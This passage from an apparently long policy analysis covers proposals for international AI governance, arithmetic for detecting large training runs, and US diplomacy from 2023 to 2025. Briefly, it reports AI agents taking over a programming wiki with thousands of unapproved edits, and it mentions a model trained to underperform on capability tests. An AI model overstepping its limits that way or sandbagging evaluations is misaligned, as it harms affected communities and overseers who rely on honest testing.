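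Anthropic set out its design for a global body in several documents in 2026. In the middle of the year, it argued for a verifiable, coordinated way to slow development if that became necessary. Its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the industry had "a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal" (ThePrint). Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, called the idea an unprecedented regime of AI arms control, possibly imperative but hard to achieve. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), they did so at a closed lunch with President Trump and other G7 leaders, which produced nothing binding.

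The fullest version is a three-step plan by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that safety work needed time to keep up. His steps were:

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
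2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the evaluators may publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. For the third step, Amodei wanted to begin with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He took that idea to the UN Security Council later in September, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

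*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. It summarises Anthropic's position as global coordination around a body that sets standards and can pause or slow the release of models. In the United States, Anthropic wants a new agency with power to test frontier models and block any that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. The other companies ask for less or for something different. Google favours an industry-funded American body to which developers would certify their own models, while Meta rejects review before release and does not discuss international cooperation. When more than 20 countries called for a possible oversight body in September 2026, *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) noted that the proposal resembled Anthropic's plan.

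Control over releases would help against misuse, since the public could not get a dangerous model until the body was satisfied. It would help less with Amodei's main worry, recursive self-improvement, because developers can use a new model inside the company to build the next one without releasing either. Anthropic has a separate idea for that, which Pielemeier and colleagues describe as a treaty with China along the lines of SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s. The first SALT agreements limited missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite without entering the other's territory, but satellites cannot show whether an AI is improving its successor.

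China might also object to the terms. Amodei wrote that pacing could provide more time without the United States losing its lead. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as American coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chinese leaders could see this offer as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, as Soviet leaders may have seen the Baruch Plan. Amodei would presumably reply that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is one of his stated reasons for opposing a complete pause.

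Critics have also objected to the plan's narrow membership. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* argues that governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies if the risks are as large as Amodei believes. It recommends a UN General Assembly process on verification and says the states most exposed to biological and cyber attack should lead in setting testing standards. A body with wider legitimacy would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Such a body would be harder to dismiss as a rich countries' club, but it would still need the consent of the same two powers.

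### How big a forbidden training run would be

Most of the stricter designs rely on finding large training runs, so it helps to know what one looks like. Take a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level at which a 2023 order by President Biden, since revoked, required American companies to report a run. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40 per cent of that. A day has 86,400 seconds:

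10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day

10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

A developer could therefore finish the run in 100 days with 29,000 chips. Each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so the run would draw about 40 megawatts. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each, a common price in 2025, would cost around $140 million. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need 145,000 of these chips for 100 days.

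MIRI's cap is a hundred times lower, so 290 chips could reach it in 100 days. Sixteen chips, the largest group allowed outside monitored sites, would need about five years, which is presumably why the drafters set that limit so low.

### Verification, from the chip factory to the staff

A chip registry would let inspectors locate chips, which they must do before they can check how the chips are used. It would give each chip an identifier at the factory, then record every sale, resale and disposal. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms because they are physical, countable and made by very few companies. TSMC makes almost all the leading chips, so a few governments could impose a registry on new ones.

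Chips already sold would be harder to trace. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips each matched an H100, they could support nearly five training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Chinese factories also make AI chips, and only the Chinese government could register those.

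*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location using the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply after five milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the server. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Such checks can show that a chip has probably left the country where it should be, but not what it is computing.

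**Monitoring data centres.** The largest AI sites draw a gigawatt or more and are visible from space. Epoch AI tracks many of them using satellite images and building permits, which requires no treaty or permission. A 40-megawatt training run is harder to identify because plenty of ordinary data centres use that much power, and satellite images cannot show whether a site is training a model or storing photographs. Electricity records and purchases of cooling equipment would narrow the search, but a government that wanted to hide a site could falsify or withhold them.

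**Checking declared runs.** Suppose a developer declares a run and gives its size. Inspectors can test the figure against a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 2.9 million chip-days. If the developer's chips ran for far longer than that, they were also used for something else.

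Inspectors could account for computing as the IAEA accounts for plutonium, by comparing a site's total capacity with the work its operator has declared. As with plutonium, small errors matter at large sites. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides ten million chip-days in 100 days. If its accounts are accurate to 1 per cent, 100,000 chip-days, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could go unexplained. That is too little to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it is more than three times MIRI's limit.

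Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a stronger test. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a full account of the run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and check that the saved records fit the account, partly by repeating short stretches of the training. The sample could be small. If a hidden run used 29,000 chips out of a registered million, checking 157 at random would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one of them:

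1 − (1 − 0.029)¹⁵⁷ ≈ 0.99

The arithmetic works only if the registry is complete and nobody can tamper with the saved records. Existing chips do not routinely keep such records.

**Inspecting sites.** Inspectors could count chips, read serial numbers and look for undeclared equipment. They could also use a device to measure traffic between chips, which would give some evidence of whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. Chips that train a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while those that answer questions can work in smaller groups. Developers would resist letting a rival's nationals near machines that hold their models' parameters. The usual suggestion is to let automatic equipment examine the confidential data and report only whether the site obeys the rules. Each government would then have to trust that the other had not tampered with the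 equipment.

An international authority could learn of violations from insiders, because a large training run needs many engineers and any of them might talk. Companies do not always report bad news themselves. In 2026 outside researchers found that OpenAI had not disclosed an episode in which its AI agents took over a German programming wiki and made more than 15,000 edits, as Nolan reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both support compulsory whistleblower protections across the industry, according to Pielemeier and colleagues. But an engineer in China who reported a secret state project to foreigners would risk prison, and an American on a classified project could face prosecution too. An agreement would have to protect such reports in law, and even then insiders might not trust the protection.

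### What works at present

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviewed methods for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It found that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblower programmes. Anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. At the time, developers had not yet built many of the devices or tested them against a determined opponent.

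A year later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar judgement in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), stating that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to pace progress deliberately and asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Amodo is more hopeful, arguing in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that rules on AI development can be verified. Both positions can be true, since a feasible method may still need years of engineering. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the skills together.

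As of late 2026, governments can spot very large data centres, follow most new chips through the supply chain and place evaluators in companies that agree, but they cannot yet confirm what an unwilling state is computing inside an ordinary building. An agreement about gigawatt campuses would be much easier to police than MIRI's treaty. Amodei's embedded evaluators are easier still, but they work only where the host cooperates. American officials who call verification unreliable are right about the strictest designs, but this is a weak argument against a scientific panel or a shared set of tests.

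### Why a compute limit weakens over time

Even perfect accounting would not keep a fixed threshold useful for long. Developers no longer have to train a model in one place. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) showed that eight separate groups of chips could match the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers across three continents. By the approximation above, that took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of our example, so it is weak evidence about frontier training by hidden networks. A wealthy government could do better by dividing 29,000 chips among ten private buildings, each of which would need only four megawatts and would attract little attention. The chips would still appear in a complete registry, so the registry matters more than the satellites.

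Better algorithms are a more serious problem. Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need an eighth as much in two years and a sixty-fourth in four, and the number of chips needed for a 100-day run would fall from 29,000 to 3,600 and then to about 450. The plausible range is five to 14 months for each halving, and the trend may not continue. But if AI systems now contribute to AI research as much as Amodei believes, the halving could well speed up.

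An authority could lower its threshold every year to compensate, but it would then have to supervise more developers each time, including universities and small companies, and search for ever smaller clusters. MIRI's proposed treaty would ban the research instead.

A simple limit also fails to cover computing done after the main training run. A model can produce better answers by working on a problem for longer or by choosing the best of many attempts. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that on problems where a small model already had some success, extra computing during use could let it beat a model 14 times larger. Someone can also download an open-weight model such as Kimi K2 Thinking and improve it without repeating the computing that Moonshot has already paid for. MIRI's separate cap on post-training is meant to address this, but 29 chips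 could reach that cap in 100 days, and 29 chips are harder to detect than 29,000.

Anthropic has accepted part of this argument in its proposals for national law. In June 2026 it published a framework that would require developers of the most capable models to test for catastrophic risks and bring in external evaluators (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply to developers that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). Anthropic wants governments to review these thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with measures of what a model can do.

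A capability threshold would not go out of date the way a computing-power threshold does, but it would be harder to verify. An inspector can estimate computing power from outside a building, while testing a model's abilities requires access to the model. A developer who expects a test can also train the model to do badly on it.

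## 2023 and 2024: Washington leads voluntary cooperation

President Joe Biden's administration pursued only the mildest of these designs. From mid-2023 until January 2025, it worked through company pledges, summit declarations, UN resolutions and joint testing by governments. It also signed one treaty, which lets each government choose how to deal with private AI developers, a freedom American negotiators had pressed for.

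### The Security Council's first meeting on AI

Britain convened the UN Security Council's first debate on AI on 18 July 2023. Guterres used the meeting to welcome calls for a new UN body to help states set up agreed "mechanisms of monitoring and governance". The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), shows that the American delegate, Jeffrey DeLaurentis, did not respond to the idea. He spoke instead about a White House meeting with AI companies, an American standards agency's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and a set of principles for automated systems. He also asked other states to endorse a US-drafted political declaration on military AI. He welcomed "continued discussions" on the Council's own role, including when and how to act against misuse.

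Silence is weak evidence of opposition, and other governments also had doubts. Brazil warned against treating AI mainly as a security matter and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly. Russia questioned whether the Council should discuss AI at all, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, by contrast, supported a central coordinating role for the UN and wanted humanity to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments". He also criticised developed countries that formed "exclusive small clubs" and obstructed the technological development of others. He named no country, but the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

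Jack Clark of Anthropic, who briefed the Council that day, gave a reason to start with something smaller than an agency. He said there were no standards or even best practices for testing frontier systems, so governments could not hold developers to account and had to rely on what companies told them. He expected any approach to fail if it began with grand policy ideas unsupported by measurements. Clark had an interest in the outcome, since his company would have been among those regulated, but he also argued that governments could not leave AI development to private firms alone.

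American policy over the next 18 months followed roughly the order he suggested. On 21 July, three days after the meeting, the White House announced voluntary pledges from seven American companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They promised to test models before release, protect them from theft and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

### Hiroshima and Bletchley

The G7 group of rich democracies turned these promises into an international code of conduct, published on 30 October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI process. In a speech transcribed in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024), Secretary of State Antony Blinken later described the code as an expansion of the American pledges under Japan's leadership. It asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 kinds of action, such as testing for risks throughout a system's life, reporting its limitations publicly and investing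 in security. The risks it lists include help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves or train other models. That last risk is close to the recursive self-improvement that Amodei put at the centre of his plan three years later.

The G7 code is voluntary for companies. The G7 set up no body to inspect developers and left each government to decide what to do at home. Biden signed his executive order on AI the day the G7 released the code. The order's requirement to report very large training runs had legal force, but only in the United States.

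Two days later, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), lists the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The declaration refers to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It also states that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" and that countries can best address them together. By signing it, an American administration endorsed the basic premise of international oversight, as did China.

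The declaration's commitments are much weaker than its account of the risks. The signatories agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop their own national policies, which might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also resolved to support a network of research on frontier safety, work through existing international forums and meet again in 2024. The declaration assigns developers of frontier models a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but it does not oblige any company to submit a model for testing and has no procedure for dealing with a government that does nothing.

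The summit's practical results came mostly from outside the declaration. The British government told the UK Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own at the same time. On the second day, a smaller group of governments agreed with leading companies that states should have a role in testing new models before release. China had joined the declaration but was not part of this group, so it was already outside the cooperation on examining models.

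### Seoul and the network of institutes

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its most specific result was a set of promises from 16 companies, nine of them American. The others included Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, describing how it would assess severe risks and at what threshold they would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

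On paper, this was a stricter promise than any government had made about AI. A developer that followed it would have to abandon a model even if a competitor went ahead. But the companies chose their own thresholds and judged whether they had crossed them. They could set a threshold high or revise it later, and no outsider had the authority to object. Still, the commitments gave outsiders a standard for measuring developers, which a general promise to be responsible does not.

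The United States, nine other countries and the European Union also declared in Seoul that their testing institutes would cooperate on the science of AI safety. Ministers from a wider group of countries said they would work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, such as models that help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement.

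The United States acted on the first of these declarations by launching the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the chair. Before the meeting, the British, Singaporean and US institutes led a first joint exercise. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, on its handling of several languages and on its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They did this partly to learn how much small differences in method change the results, since governments cannot rely on each other's findings if their institutes get different scores for the same model.

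Blinken told the Security Council that the network's recommendations would offer "practical guidance for developers". The network could not require a company to hand over a model, and neither could the American institute, which tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under voluntary agreements signed in August 2024. The institute rested on executive branch decisions rather than a law passed by Congress, so a new president could change its purpose without congressional approval. Still, of everything the administration built with other countries, the network came closest to addressing the problem Clark had raised in 2023, because it produced methods that any later and stronger body would need.

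### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The administration also wanted a text that every state could support. American diplomats drafted *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 21 March 2024. Vice President Kamala Harris welcomed it, saying that "technology with global impact, such as AI, requires global action" (Harris (2024), in *Statement from Vice President Harris on the UN General Assembly Resolution*).

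The draft initially had 55 sponsors, including every G7 member. By the day of adoption it had 123, including China and India but not Russia. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the UN General Assembly (2024) that the United States had consulted more than 120 states over several months.

Most of the resolution is about narrowing the gap in access to AI between rich and poor countries and using AI to pursue the UN's development goals. It covers only "the non-military domain". On safety, it encourages states to promote testing before release, channels for reporting flaws and misuse afterwards, protection of personal data and labels for AI-generated content. The risks it describes include discrimination, false information, accidents and "threats from malicious actors", but it mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of human control. The Bletchley Declaration, which involved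 far fewer governments, had been more explicit about both dangers.

The resolution demands little of states. It uses the verbs "encourages", "calls upon" and "invites", and asks states to act in line with their own priorities and "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". Its firmest passage calls on governments and others to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, but this is only a recommendation, and the resolution created no body to follow it up. Thomas-Greenfield also ruled out one possible claim on American companies by saying that the United States understood technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary transfer.

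China brought its own resolution to the Assembly that summer. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) started with 28 sponsors, none of them in the G7, and ended with more than 140. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the United States was among the final sponsors. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus on 1 July.

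Like the American text, China's excludes military uses. It repeats the American definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI almost word for word, but omits the requirement that systems preserve privacy. It deals mainly with training, infrastructure and finance for developing countries, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties they face. It also notes "with concern" that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder AI development and cooperation. This is probably a softened complaint about American export controls, although the text does not mention them.

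China's resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, invoked this passage against a proposed American rule to restrict investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). The American resolution of March had already used nearly identical words. Washington had therefore endorsed the phrase twice, but evidently did not think that it limited what the United States could do about Chinese technology.

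Fu also said that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. His resolution instead supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, which is an old and uncontroversial idea. It is unclear whether American negotiators had any part in that wording, but it made the resolution easier for them to sponsor. Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the process.

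Lederer took the two votes as a sign that the rivals were cooperating on the first international steps. BNN Bloomberg described the Chinese resolution as largely symbolic and part of a contest for influence. Both readings can be true, because each government gained the appearance of leadership from its own resolution and lost nothing by supporting the other's. Their support for each other's resolutions is weak evidence of how either would respond to one that imposed obligations.

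### The Council of Europe's convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024, was a better test of what the administration would accept. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. The United States is only an observer there, but it took part in the negotiations, as did Canada, Israel and Japan. The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where a system significantly affects people's rights, they must be able to get information about it, challenge its decisions and complain to an authority.

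Negotiators disagreed most about how the convention should treat private companies. The United States wanted it to apply to public bodies and let each state decide whether to extend it to business. The European Commission and many campaign groups wanted the same duties for both, because companies build most AI systems and run a large share of them.

Under the final text, every party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party must address the risks to rights, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice and can change the declaration later.

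The second option gives governments wide discretion. An American administration could cite existing consumer and civil rights law, perhaps along with the companies' voluntary pledges, as appropriate measures. A developer training a frontier model for commercial sale might then face no new duty. The treaty also excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. Even a party that chose the stricter option would have little to enforce while a dangerous model was still in training. The parties are to meet and review one another's reports, but they cannot send inspectors or impose penalties.

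The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature in Vilnius. By December the European Union and nine other countries had signed too, as Blinken told the Security Council. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. By mid-2025 none had. Biden did not send the convention to the Senate, and the United States has not ratified it since, so it does not bind the country.

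In this dispute, American negotiators objected to duties on American companies even though China was not part of the negotiation and the other governments were mostly allies, many of which already had independent courts and regulators to check compliance. This does not fit well with the idea that American governments mainly fear rules that a rival could break undetected. The negotiators may have worried that American companies would be bound while Chinese competitors were free, which would be a version of the same fear. Another, more ordinary explanation is that the administration had good reason to sign only what it could already deliver, because Congress had passed no general law on AI and a promise to regulate private developers would have been hard to keep without one.

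### The Global Digital Compact

During 2024, all UN members negotiated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. An early draft, dated 1 April, recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting AI governance". Shortly before talks resumed on 2 May, the United States released a paper responding to a panel's recommendations, probably those in the interim report that the UN's Advisory Body on AI had issued in December 2023. Devex covered the US paper under the headline *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*.

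World leaders adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. The final text gives the UN an important role in AI governance, rather than the central role proposed in the April draft. Washington was not solely responsible for that change. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states objected during the last stage of the talks, when a draft passes unless a state objects before a deadline.

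The Compact committed the UN to the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Advisory Body had recommended, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Governments were more cautious about the proposed global fund. The text reproduced in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* asks the Secretary-General only to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the proposal into account.

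In September 2024, the United States joined the consensus on the Compact, the UN's first general agreement on AI governance. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from it. American diplomats had spent much of their effort on a different question, whether the Compact would rest on human rights or on each state's control over its own part of the internet. CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now* counts the inclusion of human rights law as a win for the United States and the European Union.

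### Whether American opposition began in 2025

The Biden administration declined to support several ideas that would have given international bodies more power or put duties on American companies. Donald Trump's critics and supporters often say the United States turned against international AI governance when he returned to office, but only the open rejection began then.

| Proposal | What the administration did | Strength of the evidence |
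|---|---|---|
| A UN body to monitor and govern AI | Did not respond when Guterres raised it in July 2023 | Weak, since it rests on silence |
| A central UN role in AI governance | Issued a paper that Devex understood as dampening the UN's ambitions | Moderate; the wording was softened, but many states took part |
| Treaty duties on all private AI companies | Argued for a convention limited to public bodies | Strong; the final text keeps much of the freedom it sought |
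| An obligation to transfer AI technology | Stated that any transfer must be voluntary | Strong, and on the record |
| A treaty banning or restricting autonomous weapons | Promoted non-binding guidelines, which nearly 60 governments endorsed | Strong, and consistent with earlier policy |

The administration was willing to work through the UN. In 2024 it drafted one General Assembly resolution and sponsored another, and with Morocco it set up a UN group, open to all members, to share advice on adopting AI. It seems to have wanted countries to use the UN to agree on principles and help poorer members, while companies and a few friendly governments handled the work on frontier models. A developing country left out of that work could fairly have called the arrangement another exclusive club.

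No government presented a draft proposal for an inspecting agency, so no one can know how the administration would have answered a serious one. Blinken came closest to an answer on 19 December 2024, when he chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. He said Council members should use their collective power to "help set, update, and eventually enforce international norms on AI". DeLaurentis had said nothing similar 17 months earlier.

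Blinken did not specify which norms he meant or how the Council would enforce them, and the United States could have vetoed any such decision. He also had a month left in office, so he risked little by making the statement. The administration's votes are firmer evidence of its position. That same December, the United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI whose main purpose was to gather states' views. A year later, under Trump, it voted against the follow-up resolution.

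## 2025: Washington rejects global governance

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Biden's AI order the same day. Trump's own first order on AI does not mention international bodies, and in February Vice President JD Vance was still asking for the right kind of international rules. The administration rejected global governance of AI outright in September, at the UN Security Council.

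### A policy of dominance

On 23 January Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and the agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The budget office had 60 days to rewrite its guidance on how the government uses AI.

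These domestic changes also affected diplomacy. Without the reporting rule in Biden's order, American officials would know less about the largest training runs and would have less to share with any future international body. The review also left the US AI Safety Institute vulnerable because no law protected it.

Biden's officials also wanted the United States to lead in AI, and they restricted chip sales to China partly to protect that lead. They treated safety rules as compatible with it. Trump's order describes existing AI policies as barriers to innovation and mentions safety only in the title of the Biden order he had revoked.

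### Two refusals in Paris

France and India hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, Britain had limited its Bletchley summit to about 100 people, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries and shifted the subject from safety to investment and the adoption of AI. France had therefore begun some of the retreat from safety before Vance spoke.

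The summit statement, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), lists 58 states as signatories, including China and India, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The signatories called for AI that is open, inclusive, ethical and safe, and asked governments to avoid market concentration. They also announced a platform to support AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use. They reaffirmed their commitment to start the UN Scientific Panel and UN Global Dialogue, which the United States had already accepted in the Global Digital Compact.

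The statement imposed no duties. Its brief passage on safety praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and it mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of human control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so opposition to international constraints on its developers probably does not explain by itself why it refused to sign this text.

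The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no reasons for refusing. CSIS reports that American officials disliked the text's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The text contains many such references, including to gender equality, linguistic diversity and making AI "sustainable for people and the planet". RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* treats the explanation about diversity as widespread speculation. The explanation is plausible, because seven months later an American official complained at the UN about social equity and "climate catastrophism".

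Vance's speech is the best direct evidence of the administration's thinking. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. His main points were that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and other countries should choose the United States as a partner; that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off; that AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship; and that it should make workers more productive instead of replacing them.

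Vance did not oppose international rules as such. He said that the United States did not want to "go it alone" and that trust required international regulatory regimes that foster AI rather than strangle it. His examples of bad rules were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its General Data Protection Regulation, which covers personal data. Neither law was written to control frontier models or came from a global body. He complained that foreign governments were "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said the United States would not accept this.

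Vance also questioned the motives of companies that ask for regulation. He argued that established firms often demand it most loudly, and that governments should ask whether a safety rule would protect the public or the firm. His argument applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for bodies that would license, inspect or delay frontier models, since a new competitor might struggle to meet the requirements. The argument is weaker against a scientific panel or a summit statement, which give no company an advantage.

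Vance left before the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke. She and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, agreed with him more than his departure suggested. Von der Leyen announced €50 billion of public investment in AI. Macron also wanted to cut red tape, but added that people would not trust AI without regulation, according to DW.

Britain also refused to sign, but its stated objection was that the declaration did too little, whereas Washington apparently thought it asked for too much of the wrong thing. In a written answer to a question from the House of Lords, the British minister Twycross (2025) said that her government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Britain did sign the summit's agreements on sustainability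 and cybersecurity, and Twycross repeated the government's plan to pass an AI law that would fit within a global approach.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, questioned the British explanation, telling the BBC that it was hard to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). A government spokesman denied that Britain was following the United States, saying, "This is not about the U.S." (Newsday, 2025). The government may have wanted both a stronger text and good relations with the new administration, and the public record does not show which mattered more.

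Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the Paris list. After the summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to such meetings and would prefer to work through the UN panel and other existing bodies. India nevertheless agreed to host the next summit.

### From safety institute to CAISI

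Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the Paris summit. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the American AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The old institute had relied on voluntary agreements and had little power to limit anyone.

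Most of the institute's practical work continued. CAISI stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, and would still make voluntary agreements with developers, test their models and write guidelines. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

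But the mandate became narrower. The statement directs CAISI towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits loss of control, discrimination and other harms to individual rights, though a test for loss of control could still qualify if someone could demonstrate the danger. The word "safety" appears only in the institute's former name.

CAISI also gained the job of evaluating AI systems from rival countries, looking for hidden flaws or foreign influence in them, and assessing the state of international competition. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation is useful to buyers, but CAISI may not be a neutral tester because it is also supposed to help the United States win.

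The last of CAISI's new tasks was to represent the United States abroad to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It would also help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". CAISI still had a reason to take part in the international network of testing institutes, because a country that stays away cannot shape the standards. But the Commerce Department now wanted the same officials to develop shared methods with other governments and to stop those governments from basing rules on them that Washington considered excessive.

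### The international part of the AI Action Plan

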